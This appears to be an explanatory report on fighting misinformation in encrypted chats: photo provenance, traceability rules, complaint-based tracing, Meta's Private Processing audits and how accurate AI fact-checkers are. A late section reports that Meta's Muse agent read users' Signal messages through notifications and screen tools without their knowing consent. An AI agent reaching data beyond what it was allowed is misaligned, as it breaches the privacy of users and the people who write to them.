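The evidence for this table is weak. It comes mostly from GoWin Tools and Tracemute's *Send the photo. Not the forensics kit stapled to the back*, which discuss older kinds of metadata such as location, not C2PA. Only SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials* mentions C2PA in WhatsApp, and it reports that WhatsApp strips the credentials. But a file that arrives unchanged must still contain its credentials, so sending a signed picture as a document on WhatsApp or Telegram should preserve them, though few people forward family photographs that way.

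None of the four seems to display C2PA credentials in private chats. WhatsApp has begun testing an AI label, but WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* (2026) describes a label that administrators of public channels add to their own posts. Apple's Reference Images are a partial exception, because people can share them through Messages. 9to5Mac reports that in a test version of iOS 27, the recipient's Apple device can verify such a picture without revealing to Apple which one it is.

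In September 2026, Google Messages added a way to check how a photo, video or recording was made. On Android, a user can press and hold the file, tap "Info" and look under "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). The entry may show that a camera took the picture and that someone later edited it with AI.

A watermark could help recover a picture's manifest, the record of its history, after it has been stripped from the file. The watermark would carry an identification number that the phone would use to fetch the manifest from an online store. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) favours this combination because a watermark lasts longer than an attached manifest but holds little information. In a private chat, the lookup would weaken privacy because the store's operator would learn which picture someone was looking up.

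From January 2027, California will require large online platforms to keep provenance data where technically feasible and let users inspect it, according to Young and colleagues. It's unclear whether this requirement applies to private encrypted chats.

### Why a missing signature proves nothing

Most pictures, genuine or fake, have no credentials. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a news industry standards body, found C2PA data in 15 of the 6,845 images its tool had collected by July 2026, or 0.22% (IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*). The software developer Tim Bray, who supports the standard, wrote in *C2PA Investigations* (2025) that he had great trouble finding a suitable photograph online because social media and publishing software routinely strip the data.

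Suppose the brother thinks a picture is as likely to be fake as genuine, that 0.22% of genuine pictures carry credentials, and that no fakes do. He then finds that this one has none. The probability that it is fake rises from 50% to

1 / (1 + 0.9978) = 50.06%

so he has learned almost nothing. If 90% of genuine pictures reached him with credentials, the same calculation would give 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 91%, and a missing signature would be a real warning.

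If people distrusted pictures without provenance data, they would also suspect genuine pictures from people with old phones and from activists who strip metadata for their own safety. Young and colleagues call for further research and public education to prevent this. Until credentials are common, human experts, such as those behind India's deepfake helpline, still need to check recordings without a mark.

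### Forwarding labels and limits

None of this helps with the caption, "Polling stations close at noon tomorrow", because it is ordinary text and C2PA covers text only inside certain documents, such as PDFs. For a text message, the available evidence of origin is how it was sent and forwarded.

WhatsApp began labelling forwarded messages in 2018, after mobs in India killed about two dozen people over rumours of child kidnappers, many of which had spread through the app. It also limited forwarding in India to five chats at a time, and extended that limit worldwide in January 2019. The company said forwarding fell by about a quarter. The stricter limit of 2020 led to the 70% drop in heavily forwarded messages mentioned earlier.

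Both figures come from WhatsApp and count all forwards, including those of true messages. A simulation by some of the researchers who later studied Brazilian groups suggests that forwarding limits can delay a message considerably but can't stop a highly viral one. The delay is still useful if fact-checkers need three days. The label is weak evidence that a message is false, because people also forward true election notices and birthday videos many times.

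### India's rule on the first originator

India's Information Technology Rules of February 2021 require large messaging services to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message in India when a court or an authorised official orders it. Orders must concern serious matters, such as national security, public order or sexual offences, and officials must first consider less intrusive methods. The service doesn't have to hand over the contents of messages.

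WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021. It argued that nobody can know in advance which message a government will ask about, so it would have to keep a traceable record of every message. It said this would undermine end-to-end encryption and violate the right to privacy. The government replied that privacy is not absolute and that the rule applies only to grave offences. The court had not decided the case by April 2024, when WhatsApp's lawyer said the service would leave India if forced to break encryption.

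WhatsApp is right that the rule would affect everyone. One proposed method would store a hash of each message with the sender's identity. The company could not read a message from its hash, but an official who already had a copy of any message, whether a call to violence or a leaked government memo, could ask who first sent it.

The first originator may also be someone who didn't write the message. If the sister copied the polling caption from Facebook, she would be the first to send it on WhatsApp, though someone else wrote it. If a rumour arrives from abroad, the rules treat the first person in India to send it as its originator.

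### Tracing a message after a report

Cryptographers have looked for ways to trace only the messages that recipients report. In a scheme by Tyagi and colleagues, the messenger stores a small encrypted pointer from each forwarded message to the one before it. It can't read these pointers until a recipient reports a message and hands over the key to that message's pointer. Each pointer then unlocks the one before it, so the messenger can trace the message back to the original sender while all other messages stay private.

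Liu, Roche and colleagues (2021) object in *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* that a single report is enough to trace a message. A government agent who receives a leaked document could report it and expose the leaker and the people who passed it on. The messenger also has to store data for every message anyone sends.

### FACTS and its complaint counter

Liu and colleagues proposed FACTS, the Fuzzy Anonymous Complaint Tally System, which reveals a message and its originator only after many recipients complain. They reason that harmful false messages spread widely and will draw many complaints, while a leak usually reaches only a few people.

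When the sister types her caption, her phone combines it with a random number and sends the server a hash of the result. The server encrypts her identity with a key that only it holds, signs the hash and the encrypted identity together, and returns them as a tag. The tag stays with the message when people forward it. Recipients' phones can check the signature, so nobody can falsely attribute the message to someone else, but they can't read her name. Because of the random number, the server can't hash a sentence it suspects and look up who sent it.

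The system then has to count complaints without showing the server which message each one is about. The server keeps a public 12-megabyte table of 96 million slots, each holding a 0 or a 1. Every message has its own random set of slots, which only its recipients can work out, and every user has a fixed set. To complain, the brother's phone looks for a slot in both sets that still holds a 0 and asks the server to change it to a 1. If it finds none, it asks the server to change another slot in his set, so the server sees the same kind of request either way.

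Suppose the threshold is 1,000 complaints and the table must handle a million complaints a day. Each message then gets 7,409 slots and each user about 47,310, so the two sets share on average

7,409 × 47,310 / 96,000,000 ≈ 3.65 slots

and have none in common only about one time in 40. Complaints about other messages also fill some of the message's slots by chance, about 77 after a million complaints. A thousand complaints about the caption itself would add roughly 965 more, a little under 1,000 because some phones find no free shared slot. So once a complaining phone counts about 1,043 filled slots, it sends the message and its tag to the server, which decrypts the originator's identity.

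The count is approximate, but in simulations with thresholds from 100 to 1,000, the average number of complaints needed stayed close to the target, with a standard deviation of at most about 3.5%. The method suits thresholds in the hundreds or more, so it wouldn't catch a rumour confined to a few family groups. The table also fills up and needs regular resetting, so complaints about a rumour that spreads slowly might never reach the threshold.

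Coordinated complaints are the main weakness. If a thousand party supporters receive the genuine photograph of ballot-stuffing and all complain, the messenger's operator learns who first sent it. They need a copy with the original tag, which is easy to get once a picture has gone viral. Fewer people might be enough, because each account shares three or four slots with the message. By the design's own numbers, fewer than 300 accounts could fill the required slots if the server let each of them complain several times. The design limits complaints per user, so the number of accounts needed depends largely on how low the operator sets that limit.

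Liu and colleagues suggest that a person should review the message before the company acts on it. That could save the sender from a ban, but by then the company already has the message and the sender's name. The company can also see from the server who complains and when. If a woman messages her brother and he complains a moment later, the company can guess whose message upset him.

### A genuine old photograph with a false caption

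Suppose the sister's photograph of the locked school gate is genuine. Someone took it on a Sunday in 2024 with a camera that digitally signs its images, and her brother receives the unaltered file. Every origin check then works as intended, even though the caption about polling stations is false.

| Check | What the brother or the messenger learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA credentials | A camera took the picture in 2024, and nobody has edited it | When polling stations close |
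| AI watermark | The detector finds none | The caption, which has no watermark either |
| Forwarding label | People have forwarded the message many times | Whether it is true |
| Tracing after a report | Who first sent the message in the app | Whether that person wrote it or believed it |
| FACTS | The message and its first sender, after enough complaints | Whether the complaints were justified |

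The date is the most useful clue. If the brother looks for it, he will see that the picture can't show tomorrow's closed polling station. The date would also expose an old flood photograph that someone presents as today's. But Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the date without detection, and cameras that sign their pictures have existed for only a few years, so most recycled photographs won't have a signed date. A list of debunked pictures would work better for a recycled photograph if fact-checkers had already seen it.

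The credentials could even do harm. A brother who sees that the picture is an unedited camera photograph may trust the caption more, although the signature covers only the picture.

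## Whether an assistant can read a message without breaking encryption

Supporters of in-app assistants say a company's AI can check a message while the chat stays encrypted. Opponents of inspection say the encryption has failed once a company's computers read the message. They disagree partly about facts, such as how well a sealed processor protects the data inside it, and partly about what end-to-end encryption is supposed to guarantee.

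*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) defines end-to-end encryption strictly, so that nobody except the sender and the recipients may learn anything about a message's content, including anything computed from it. A company would breach this definition even if it learned only the first letter of a message, or if it learned that the sister's caption matched a known hoax about voting hours without ever seeing the caption.

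The cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote a reply to the paper, describes a narrower guarantee, in which end-to-end encryption delivers a message securely but doesn't cover what the recipient's phone does with it afterwards. Under that guarantee, the brother's phone could send the caption to any assistant without breaking the encryption. Green thinks the company might still be breaking a promise, because a customer who has read that nobody else can see her messages won't expect her brother's phone to upload them.

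The sister probably cares less about the definition than about who ends up with her words. That depends on where the assistant runs.

### Four ways to process a message

| Where the model runs | Who could read the text | What users must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the phone | Only the people in the chat | The phone and the app, as with any message | Smaller, weaker models |
| In a trusted execution environment | Nobody else, if the seal holds | The chip makers, the server's owner and its partners | Little loss of speed, but hard to build securely |
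| On a server, under homomorphic encryption | Nobody else | The mathematics and the app | Far too slow and expensive for a large language model |
| On a server, in readable form | The company, and anyone who hacks it or obtains a court order | The company's policies and security | None in speed or quality |

Knodel and colleagues consider processing on the phone fully compatible with encryption, but phones can run only relatively small models. Apple's main on-device model had about three billion parameters when they wrote, while the largest models on servers can have trillions. Green points out that phones also range from $1,400 flagships to ones that cost a couple of hundred dollars or less. An assistant that ran only on the phone would work best for people with expensive phones.

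Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that it can't read. Suppose the server must add 7 and 4 without learning either number. The phone adds a random secret to each, 58 to the first and 71 to the second, and sends 65 and 75. The server adds these to get 140 and keeps only the last two digits, 40. The phone then subtracts the last two digits of the sum of its secrets, 29, and gets 11. The server saw only 65 and 75, which could have stood for any two numbers.

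A fully homomorphic scheme also handles multiplication, so in principle a server could run a whole language model this way. But each step takes far more computation than it would on readable data. Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate by Zama, a company that develops the technology, of about $5,000 per word for an average-sized language model. A 40-word answer about polling hours would then cost about $200,000. The estimate dates from early 2025 or before, but the price would have to fall a millionfold to reach half a cent per word. Green adds that the best schemes can run only very small models, which a phone could run by itself. Narrow tasks are still feasible, such as the encrypted classifier for health misinformation mentioned earlier.

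In a trusted execution environment, the model works on readable text inside a sealed part of the server's processor. The text arrives encrypted with a key that exists only on the phone and in that sealed part. This is fast enough for large models. When Meta launched Incognito Chat on such servers, it used Muse Spark, its most powerful model at the time, according to the technology site Apfelpatient. The quality of written answers suffered little. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* calls the launch the most significant structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years.

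The fourth way is to process readable text on ordinary servers. This needs no special engineering and puts no limits on the assistant, which can use the strongest model, examine a photograph and search the web. The company can also keep the text. Knodel and colleagues found in early 2025 that WhatsApp users could not stop Meta from training on what they asked Meta AI.

### Private Processing, step by step

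The steps below combine Meta's April 2025 description of Private Processing with *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), a review of the message summaries for the security company NCC Group. Suppose the brother opens the family group, finds 80 unread messages and taps the button for a summary.

1. His phone obtains an anonymous credential from Meta, a token showing that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app. The phone scrambles the token before Meta signs it and unscrambles it afterwards, so Meta can later recognise its signature but not whose token it is.
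2. The phone fetches the public key of Meta's gateway from an outside company. If Meta handed out the key itself, it could give him a unique one and recognise him by it.
3. The phone connects through a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. Fastly sees his IP address but can't read the request. Meta's gateway receives the request but not his address.
4. The sealed server proves what software it is running, a step called attestation. Its processor signs a fingerprint of the software, and the phone compares this with a public log kept by another infrastructure company, Cloudflare. If the fingerprint is not in the log, the phone sends nothing.
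5. The phone encrypts the messages with a temporary key that only it and the sealed server hold, and sends them.
6. A language model reads the messages inside the seal and writes the summary. A second sealed model checks whether the summary meets Meta's standards.
7. The server encrypts the summary, returns it and keeps neither the messages nor the key. Someone who broke into the server the next day could not recover them.

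The request contains the text of each message and its sender's display name, so the server receives the sister's name along with her message. When NCC Group examined the system, pictures stayed on the phone, though the Android app sent their captions. The iPhone app sent only text messages.

WhatsApp uses Private Processing for message summaries, Incognito Chat, Side Chat and, according to Heise's *Writing Help*, suggestions on how to word a message. It doesn't use Private Processing for the ordinary chat with Meta AI, "@Meta AI" in a group or the "Ask Meta AI" option on a single message.

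A summary needs only the messages, but fact-checking the polling hours requires a web search, which sends a query outside the sealed server. Knodel and colleagues note that programs in such environments generally can't make internet requests, because isolation protects the data. Side Chat can search the web, according to WABetaInfo. A search for "polling hours tomorrow" reveals almost nothing, but one that quoted a sentence about a neighbour's arrest could identify the people involved, even if the search were anonymous.

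### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security companies, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, to look for weaknesses. NCC Group spent 115 working days on the summary service in the first half of 2025, mostly reading source code, and reported 21 problems. In one of the most serious, the software that manages Meta's servers could have attached extra network connections to the sealed machine and leaked messages through them. In another, Meta itself was supplying the key in step 2. By the end of the review, Meta had fixed 16 of the problems, and the other five were low-risk or informational.

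Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, after 12 weeks of work. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four flaws in detail.

| Flaw | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded some settings after the processor had taken the software's fingerprint | A Meta insider could have added a setting that loaded code to copy every message | The server accepts only safe settings |
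| The fingerprint left out the tables that describe the server's hardware | Someone controlling the server could have invented a device with access to the sealed memory | The server verifies the tables when it starts |
| The phone believed the processor's own report of its security updates | An attacker could have used an outdated processor with known holes | The phone checks a certificate signed by AMD, the chip maker |
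| The proof in step 4 had no time limit | An attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its proof on a fake server indefinitely | Each proof includes a random number from the phone's connection |

In all four cases, the phone's check would have passed even though the messages were exposed. Attestation only shows that the items in the fingerprint are correct, so leaving out a single item can defeat it.

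Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly. It left eight low-severity or informational issues unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that sealed processors can support private AI features if engineers get hundreds of details right, and that the flaws lay in Meta's implementation rather than in the idea. Meta deserves some credit for publishing the results.

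But both audits predate Incognito Chat and Side Chat, and NCC Group's covered only message summaries. NCC Group did not examine Fastly, Cloudflare or the chip makers. It warned that users still have to trust Meta not to hide anything harmful in its unpublished code, to guard its signing keys, and not to conspire with Fastly or Cloudflare. Trail of Bits adds that outsiders still can't fully rebuild the server software to confirm that it matches the published version.

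### Attacks on the processors

The security of even a flawless implementation depends on the chip. Meta acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly bypassed the protections of trusted execution environments. Trail of Bits cites recently published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's versions, and says AMD's protections don't fully cover advanced physical attacks. Knodel and colleagues write that known techniques can't fully prevent some attacks.

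NCC Group was less concerned about physical tampering because it requires access to the machine, custom tools, rare skills, time and perhaps luck. This is reassuring about outside hackers, but less so for someone who distrusts Meta, which owns the machines and decides who enters the building.

Meta's main defense is the relay in step 3, which keeps Meta from knowing who sent each request, so an insider can't steer a chosen person to a tampered server. As a made-up example, suppose Meta runs 10,000 of these servers and an insider has tampered with one. If the brother makes 100 requests, the chance that at least one reaches that server is about 1%. But if all users together make 100 million requests a day, the insider collects about 10,000 of them. The design protects a particular journalist or dissident much better than it protects the public as a whole.

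Ordinary encryption relies on mathematical problems that experts have failed to solve efficiently in decades of trying. Sealed processors are newer, and researchers keep finding security flaws in them. Green says Apple's similar system offers a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption but is much better than letting a company process readable text. That seems true of Private Processing too. Meta makes the stronger claim that Private Processing preserves WhatsApp's core privacy promise.

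### The recommendations of Knodel and colleagues

The strictest of Knodel and colleagues' four recommendations is that no company should use encrypted messages to train a model that other people can query. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data almost word for word, so a stranger's question could bring up the sister's message. Differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's data can affect a model much, reduces this risk. But it would meet the standard of encryption only if her message had no effect on the model, and then there would be no point in training on it.

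They recommend running the model on the phone wherever possible. If the text has to leave the phone, no third party should be able to see or use it without breaking encryption, and the company should use it only to answer that user's request. In their view, sealed servers don't meet the first condition because they rely on hardware rather than cryptography. Homomorphic encryption would meet it, but it is not yet practical.

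The second condition limits fact-checking because it rules out collecting even statistics on what people ask. If 50,000 people asked an assistant about the same polling hoax the night before an election, the company could not count them or alert the election authority. Tipline staff learn about rumours from surges like this.

On disclosure, they say a messenger should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses the content of any conversation by default. They criticise a notice that WhatsApp showed in November 2024 to people opening Meta AI for the first time. It said that "personal messages" stay encrypted, which someone could easily take to include messages to the assistant. Zoom settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over a similar claim, after advertising end-to-end encryption that it did not provide on all calls.

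Finally, they want AI features to stay off until the user agrees to turn them on. Apple met this standard when it introduced its AI features in 2024, but it turned them on by default a few months later.

Green welcomed the paper but said he disagreed with some of its conclusions, which he did not list. His own argument differs most clearly on consent and on where the model runs. He expects little from the law. He predicts that American companies will bury consent in terms of service that nobody reads, and that European ones will ask for it with a new kind of cookie banner. If AI features become as common as their makers hope, he doubts that people will have much real choice.

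He also thinks it will eventually stop mattering whether the model runs on the phone or in a sealed server. Once a capable assistant can read everything on the phone, the main concern is who may query it. A government could ask whether the owner has written anything resembling hate speech, and call this private because no officer reads the messages. Knodel and colleagues share some of this worry, warning that access built for a useful assistant could also be used to track people.

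Green's point is a reason to prefer a narrow tool for fact-checking. A phone that compares pictures with a public list can report only whether a picture is on that list, whereas an assistant that can judge whether a message is false can also report which false messages a person has forwarded.

### When others wrote the messages

Better engineering doesn't settle whether the brother may share his sister's messages without her consent. Green asks whether WhatsApp's notice that a group is encrypted would still be accurate if another member turned on a service that uploaded everyone's messages.

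Knodel and colleagues agree that the recipient of a message could paste it into ChatGPT without breaking encryption. But they argue that WhatsApp promised not to process the sender's messages, and that an AI button built into the app would routinely break that promise for everyone.

The law offers little help to the other people in a conversation, because it treats consent as one person's permission. Knodel and colleagues point out that one person normally can't consent for another, and that a conversation belongs to everyone in it. Some scholars argue that when data concerns a group, only the group can agree to its use.

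Group consent is hard to turn into a setting. Suppose each member of a group is 90% likely to agree, independently of the others. If the assistant needed everyone's consent, a family of five would allow it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a group of 50 about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). If one person's consent were enough, nearly every group would allow the assistant. Knodel and colleagues say that designers must consider group consent, but don't propose a rule.

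The problem nearly disappears if the model runs on the brother's phone, because her words go to nobody new. Running the model on a sealed server reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because she has to trust a system she did not choose.

### Advanced Chat Privacy and a false rumour

In April 2025, WhatsApp introduced Advanced Chat Privacy for members reluctant to have AI in their chats. According to EFF, it restricts AI features, stops members from exporting the chat as a file, and stops pictures and videos from downloading automatically to their phones. Meta says the restricted features include mentioning Meta AI in the chat. Blocking exports also matters because an exported file is the easiest way to give a whole conversation to another company's assistant.

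Knodel and colleagues recommend keeping the assistant off until people ask for it, but WhatsApp leaves it available until someone uses the setting to opt out, one chat at a time.

Knodel and colleagues also rank apps in five categories, from strict end-to-end encryption to none, and placed WhatsApp in the second in March 2025. Under their rules, an app drops to the fourth category, where they put Telegram, if it has an assistant that is incompatible with encryption, is on by default, and can be switched off only in particular chats. Read literally, these rules now put WhatsApp in the fourth category too. That seems too harsh, because Telegram can read every ordinary chat, while Meta can read only what someone passes to the assistant. The ranking accounts for what users can switch off but not for how much text leaves the phone.

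The viral message that EFF corrected urged group administrators to switch the setting on, claiming that otherwise AI could open their group messages, see phone numbers and take personal data from their phones. A WhatsApp spokesperson called these claims "completely false" in Africa Check's *That viral WhatsApp warning is wrong*. WhatsApp has an interest in denying them, and Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, disclosed that 20% of its 2024 income came from Meta's fact-checking programme. But EFF, which often criticises Meta, reached the same conclusion, as did Germany's federal data protection authority, according to tuenews (2026), which found the message still circulating in July 2026.

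The rumour probably lasts because part of it is true: AI can receive messages from a private chat if a member shares them.

### Could Meta's Muse reach encrypted chats?

In October 2026, Jagran's *WhatsApp में अब AI भी पढ़ेगा आपके पर्सनल मैसेज* (2026) ("Will AI now read your personal messages in WhatsApp too?") reported that a tipster, Abhishek Yadav, had posted screenshots of unreleased text in WhatsApp's code. According to the text, users could give Meta's AI agent, Muse, access to their end-to-end encrypted chats, which they would unlock with a PIN created in Messenger. Meta had launched Muse the month before to carry out tasks for its users.

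Meta had not commented when the story appeared, and no confirmation seems to have followed. Text in unreleased code shows that someone at the company was working on a feature, but companies drop many features before release. The screenshots also describe access that the user grants, which is different from Meta opening chats by itself.

If the feature did appear, its privacy would depend on where Muse runs. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that each user gets a private virtual machine on Meta's infrastructure, and that Meta may use queries sent to its models unless the user opts out. Meta was working on a confidential version that it could not see into, and hoped to release it by the end of the year. Until that version is released, connecting Muse to a WhatsApp chat would probably put readable messages on computers that Meta can inspect.

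Meta's AI agent, Muse, has already reached encrypted messages, apparently through phone notifications. In November, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) described internal posts in which Meta employees complained about the agent. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, though she had never knowingly given it access to other apps. A colleague found that on Android phones Muse had permission by default to read notifications, which can contain the text of incoming messages.

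Reuters then repeated the test with Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse read Signal messages through notifications on an Android phone, and through Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Meta called the employees' reports isolated incidents and said that many were hallucinations, which it had fixed. Hallucinations may well explain some of the posts, but not the access that Reuters reproduced.

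None of this required breaking Signal's encryption or getting help from Signal. If the sister had sent her caption over Signal to a brother with Muse on his Android phone, the agent could have read it from the notification before he opened the chat.

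## How accurate an assistant must be, and how accurate assistants are

Even an assistant that leaks nothing is of little use as a fact-checker unless its verdicts are usually right. How often they are right depends partly on which messages it checks. Its warnings could be right nine times out of ten when people ask it about messages they doubt, but less than one time in ten when it checks every incoming message.

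### How precision depends on what people check

Four percentages describe a checker's results. Prevalence is the share of checked messages that are false. Sensitivity is the share of false messages that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of true messages that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are false, or the chance that a given warning is right.

Precision follows from the other three. Suppose a checker examines N messages, with prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity t. Of the N × p false messages, it flags N × p × s. Of the N × (1 − p) true ones, it wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × (1 − t). Dividing the right warnings by all the warnings cancels out N:

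precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t))

A checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity could be used in two ways. People could ask it about 1,000 messages, half of them false, or it could automatically check a million messages, 1% of them false.

| | 1,000 requested checks | 1 million automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| False messages | 500 | 10,000 |
| True messages | 500 | 990,000 |
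| Right warnings | 450 | 9,000 |
| Wrong warnings | 50 | 99,000 |
| False messages missed | 50 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 8% |

The automatic checker gives so many wrong warnings because it checks so many true messages. Catching more of the false messages would hardly help, since even with perfect sensitivity it would give 10,000 right warnings and 99,000 wrong ones. To reach 90% precision with 9,000 right warnings, it could give only 1,000 wrong ones among 990,000 true messages, which requires a specificity of about 99.9%.

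A designer can raise specificity by having the checker flag only the clearest cases, though it would then miss more false messages. If it caught only half of them but reached 99.9% specificity, it would give 5,000 correct warnings and 990 wrong ones, for a precision of 83%.

Nobody knows what share of private messages is false, so the 1% is an assumption. In the political groups that Reis and colleagues studied, debunked pictures made up 6.5% of the images in Brazil and under 0.4% in India. If 6.5% of messages were false, the same checker would have a precision of about 38%. Family chats probably contain fewer false messages than political groups do.

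The example somewhat understates the precision of automatic checks, because most messages make no claim that a checker could dispute. If 900,000 of the million messages are greetings, shopping lists and the like, and the checker never flags those, it gives wrong warnings on 9,000 of the 90,000 true claims, as many as the right ones. Precision rises to 50%, still far below the 90% for requested checks.

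Matching pictures against a list of known fakes avoids most of this problem. At Scheffler and Mayer's estimate of 3 accidental matches per 100 million images, checking a million harmless pictures would have about a 1 in 33 chance of producing a wrong match. Most of the remaining false alarms come from genuine pictures that someone once used misleadingly. A language model that judges new claims has a far higher error rate.

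### When a warning does more good than harm

Whether 50% precision is good enough depends on what the warnings do. Let B be the benefit of a right warning and C the cost of a wrong one, both compared with showing no warning. If the precision is P, the average effect of a warning is

P × B − (1 − P) × C

which is positive only when

P > C / (B + C)

If a wrong warning does as much harm as a right one does good, the checker should warn only when its precision is above 50%. If a wrong warning does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. The automatic checker with 8% precision gives 11 wrong warnings for each right one, so it is worth having only if a right warning does more than 11 times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

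For voting messages, B and C may be about equal. A warning about the sister's false caption could save her brother's vote, but a wrong warning about a true message that his polling station has moved could send him to the old address and make him lose his vote. Precision could be much lower for messages about a miracle cure that people take instead of their medicine, because a right warning could save a life, while a wrong warning about a harmless herbal tea does little harm.

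Someone who has seen many false alarms will probably stop reading warnings, including the correct ones. A wrong warning in a family group also embarrasses the person who sent the message, as Auntie Meiyu's public corrections can, so a group bot needs higher precision than a private panel.

A checker that estimates the probability that each message is false can apply the rule to one message at a time, warning whenever that probability exceeds C / (B + C). This works only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the messages it rates 70% likely to be false really are false.

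### The value of declining to answer

An automatic checker can stay silent, but someone who asks an assistant a question expects a reply. The assistant can call a message true or false, or say that it doesn't know. By the same rule, if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant should say it doesn't know unless it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Suppose people ask an assistant 100 questions. It is right 95% of the time on 60 of them and 55% of the time on the other 40, which are perhaps about events of the past few hours. If it answers everything, it gives 79 right answers and 21 wrong ones. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 3, it scores 16. If it declines the 40 hard questions, it gives 57 right answers and 3 wrong ones and scores 48, three times as much despite 22 fewer right answers.

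This benefit depends on the assistant declining the questions that it would get wrong, but an assistant can also decline for other reasons. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports how often chatbots failed to debunk false claims that favour the Chinese government. Lin and Blachez ran the test for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. These refusals spread no falsehoods, but they left the false claims uncorrected.

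When an assistant declines to answer, it should at least tell the reader where to look. If it can't confirm the polling hours, it could give the brother the election authority's website, which would take him a minute to check and is much better than a guess.

### What people ask Grok to check

The assumption that half of the messages people ask to have checked are false is close to the share on X. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, took a 10% random sample of the replies from January and February 2026 in which people tagged Grok and used phrases such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 queries. After they excluded deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 29,294 posts remained.

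Of all the posts Grok answered about, it rated 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge 2.1%. Of the 19,042 it rated clearly true or false, it rated 51.4% true. A smaller AI model sorted Grok's answers into these groups. Two people checked 100 of them, and when both a person and the model read an answer as a verdict of true or false, they agreed at least 96% of the time.

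Some people who tagged Grok were mocking a post instead of questioning it. The model classified about a quarter of the queries as rhetorical or as containing no question, but excluding these queries raised the share of true posts only to 53.2%.

Tiplines seem to receive a larger share of falsehoods. Fact-checkers gave verdicts on the truth of 196 claims from India's 2021 elections, rating 30% true and the rest false or partially false. At a prevalence of 70%, the checker in the example above would have a precision of about 95%. Private chats could differ from both, since people may be slower to doubt relatives than strangers on X.

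Grok's ratings can be wrong, so Wack and Warren checked them by giving 600 of the queries to Perplexity, an AI search engine. Among the posts it could resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity were always right, Grok's precision would be about 80%, and its "false" verdicts would be worth giving as long as a wrong one did less than four times as much harm as a right one did good. Grok's sensitivity would be about 83% and its specificity about 82%, both lower than in the example. But Perplexity makes mistakes too, so Grok's true rates could be higher or lower.

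Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link that users could check, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence. Human fact-checkers who belong to the International Fact-Checking Network have to show their sources. Grok's advantage was speed, with a median reply time of 59 seconds.

### How often assistants agree with fact-checkers

Researchers usually judge an assistant's accuracy by comparing its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. They hired professional fact-checkers to rate a sample of the posts.

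The results changed as the study grew. Wack and Warren report the newest figures, from a September 2026 version titled *Fact-checking using AI*.

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In the February version, Perplexity agreed with the fact-checkers 57.7% of the time, and both bots agreed with them significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. In the September version, the gap between Grok and the humans was 1.4 percentage points, down from 9.5. With fewer than 200 posts, chance can move such percentages by several points. The two versions may also not be directly comparable, because the September figure is for the model Grok-3, while the February version separates the bot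 on X from the versions of Grok that developers can use directly. Those developer versions agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

The bots often disagreed with each other too. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and for 13.6% one rated the claim true and the other false. Wack and Warren's higher figures of 80% to 84% come from a comparison that left out Grok's mixed verdicts and any post that Perplexity could not resolve. If the brother asks one assistant and his sister asks the other, they have roughly a one in seven chance of getting opposite answers, at least for the kinds of posts that people question on X.

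### Why agreement with fact-checkers is not accuracy

It would be wrong to conclude that Grok is right 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only slightly more often, and they can't all be right when they disagree. Suppose two fact-checkers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

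0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

If human fact-checkers judge claims as true or false and each is right 80% of the time, an assistant that was always right would agree with each of them only 80% of the time. An assistant that was also right 80% of the time, and whose errors were independent of theirs, would agree with each of them 68% of the time. The 32% disagreement could be mistaken for the assistant's error rate, which would be 20%.

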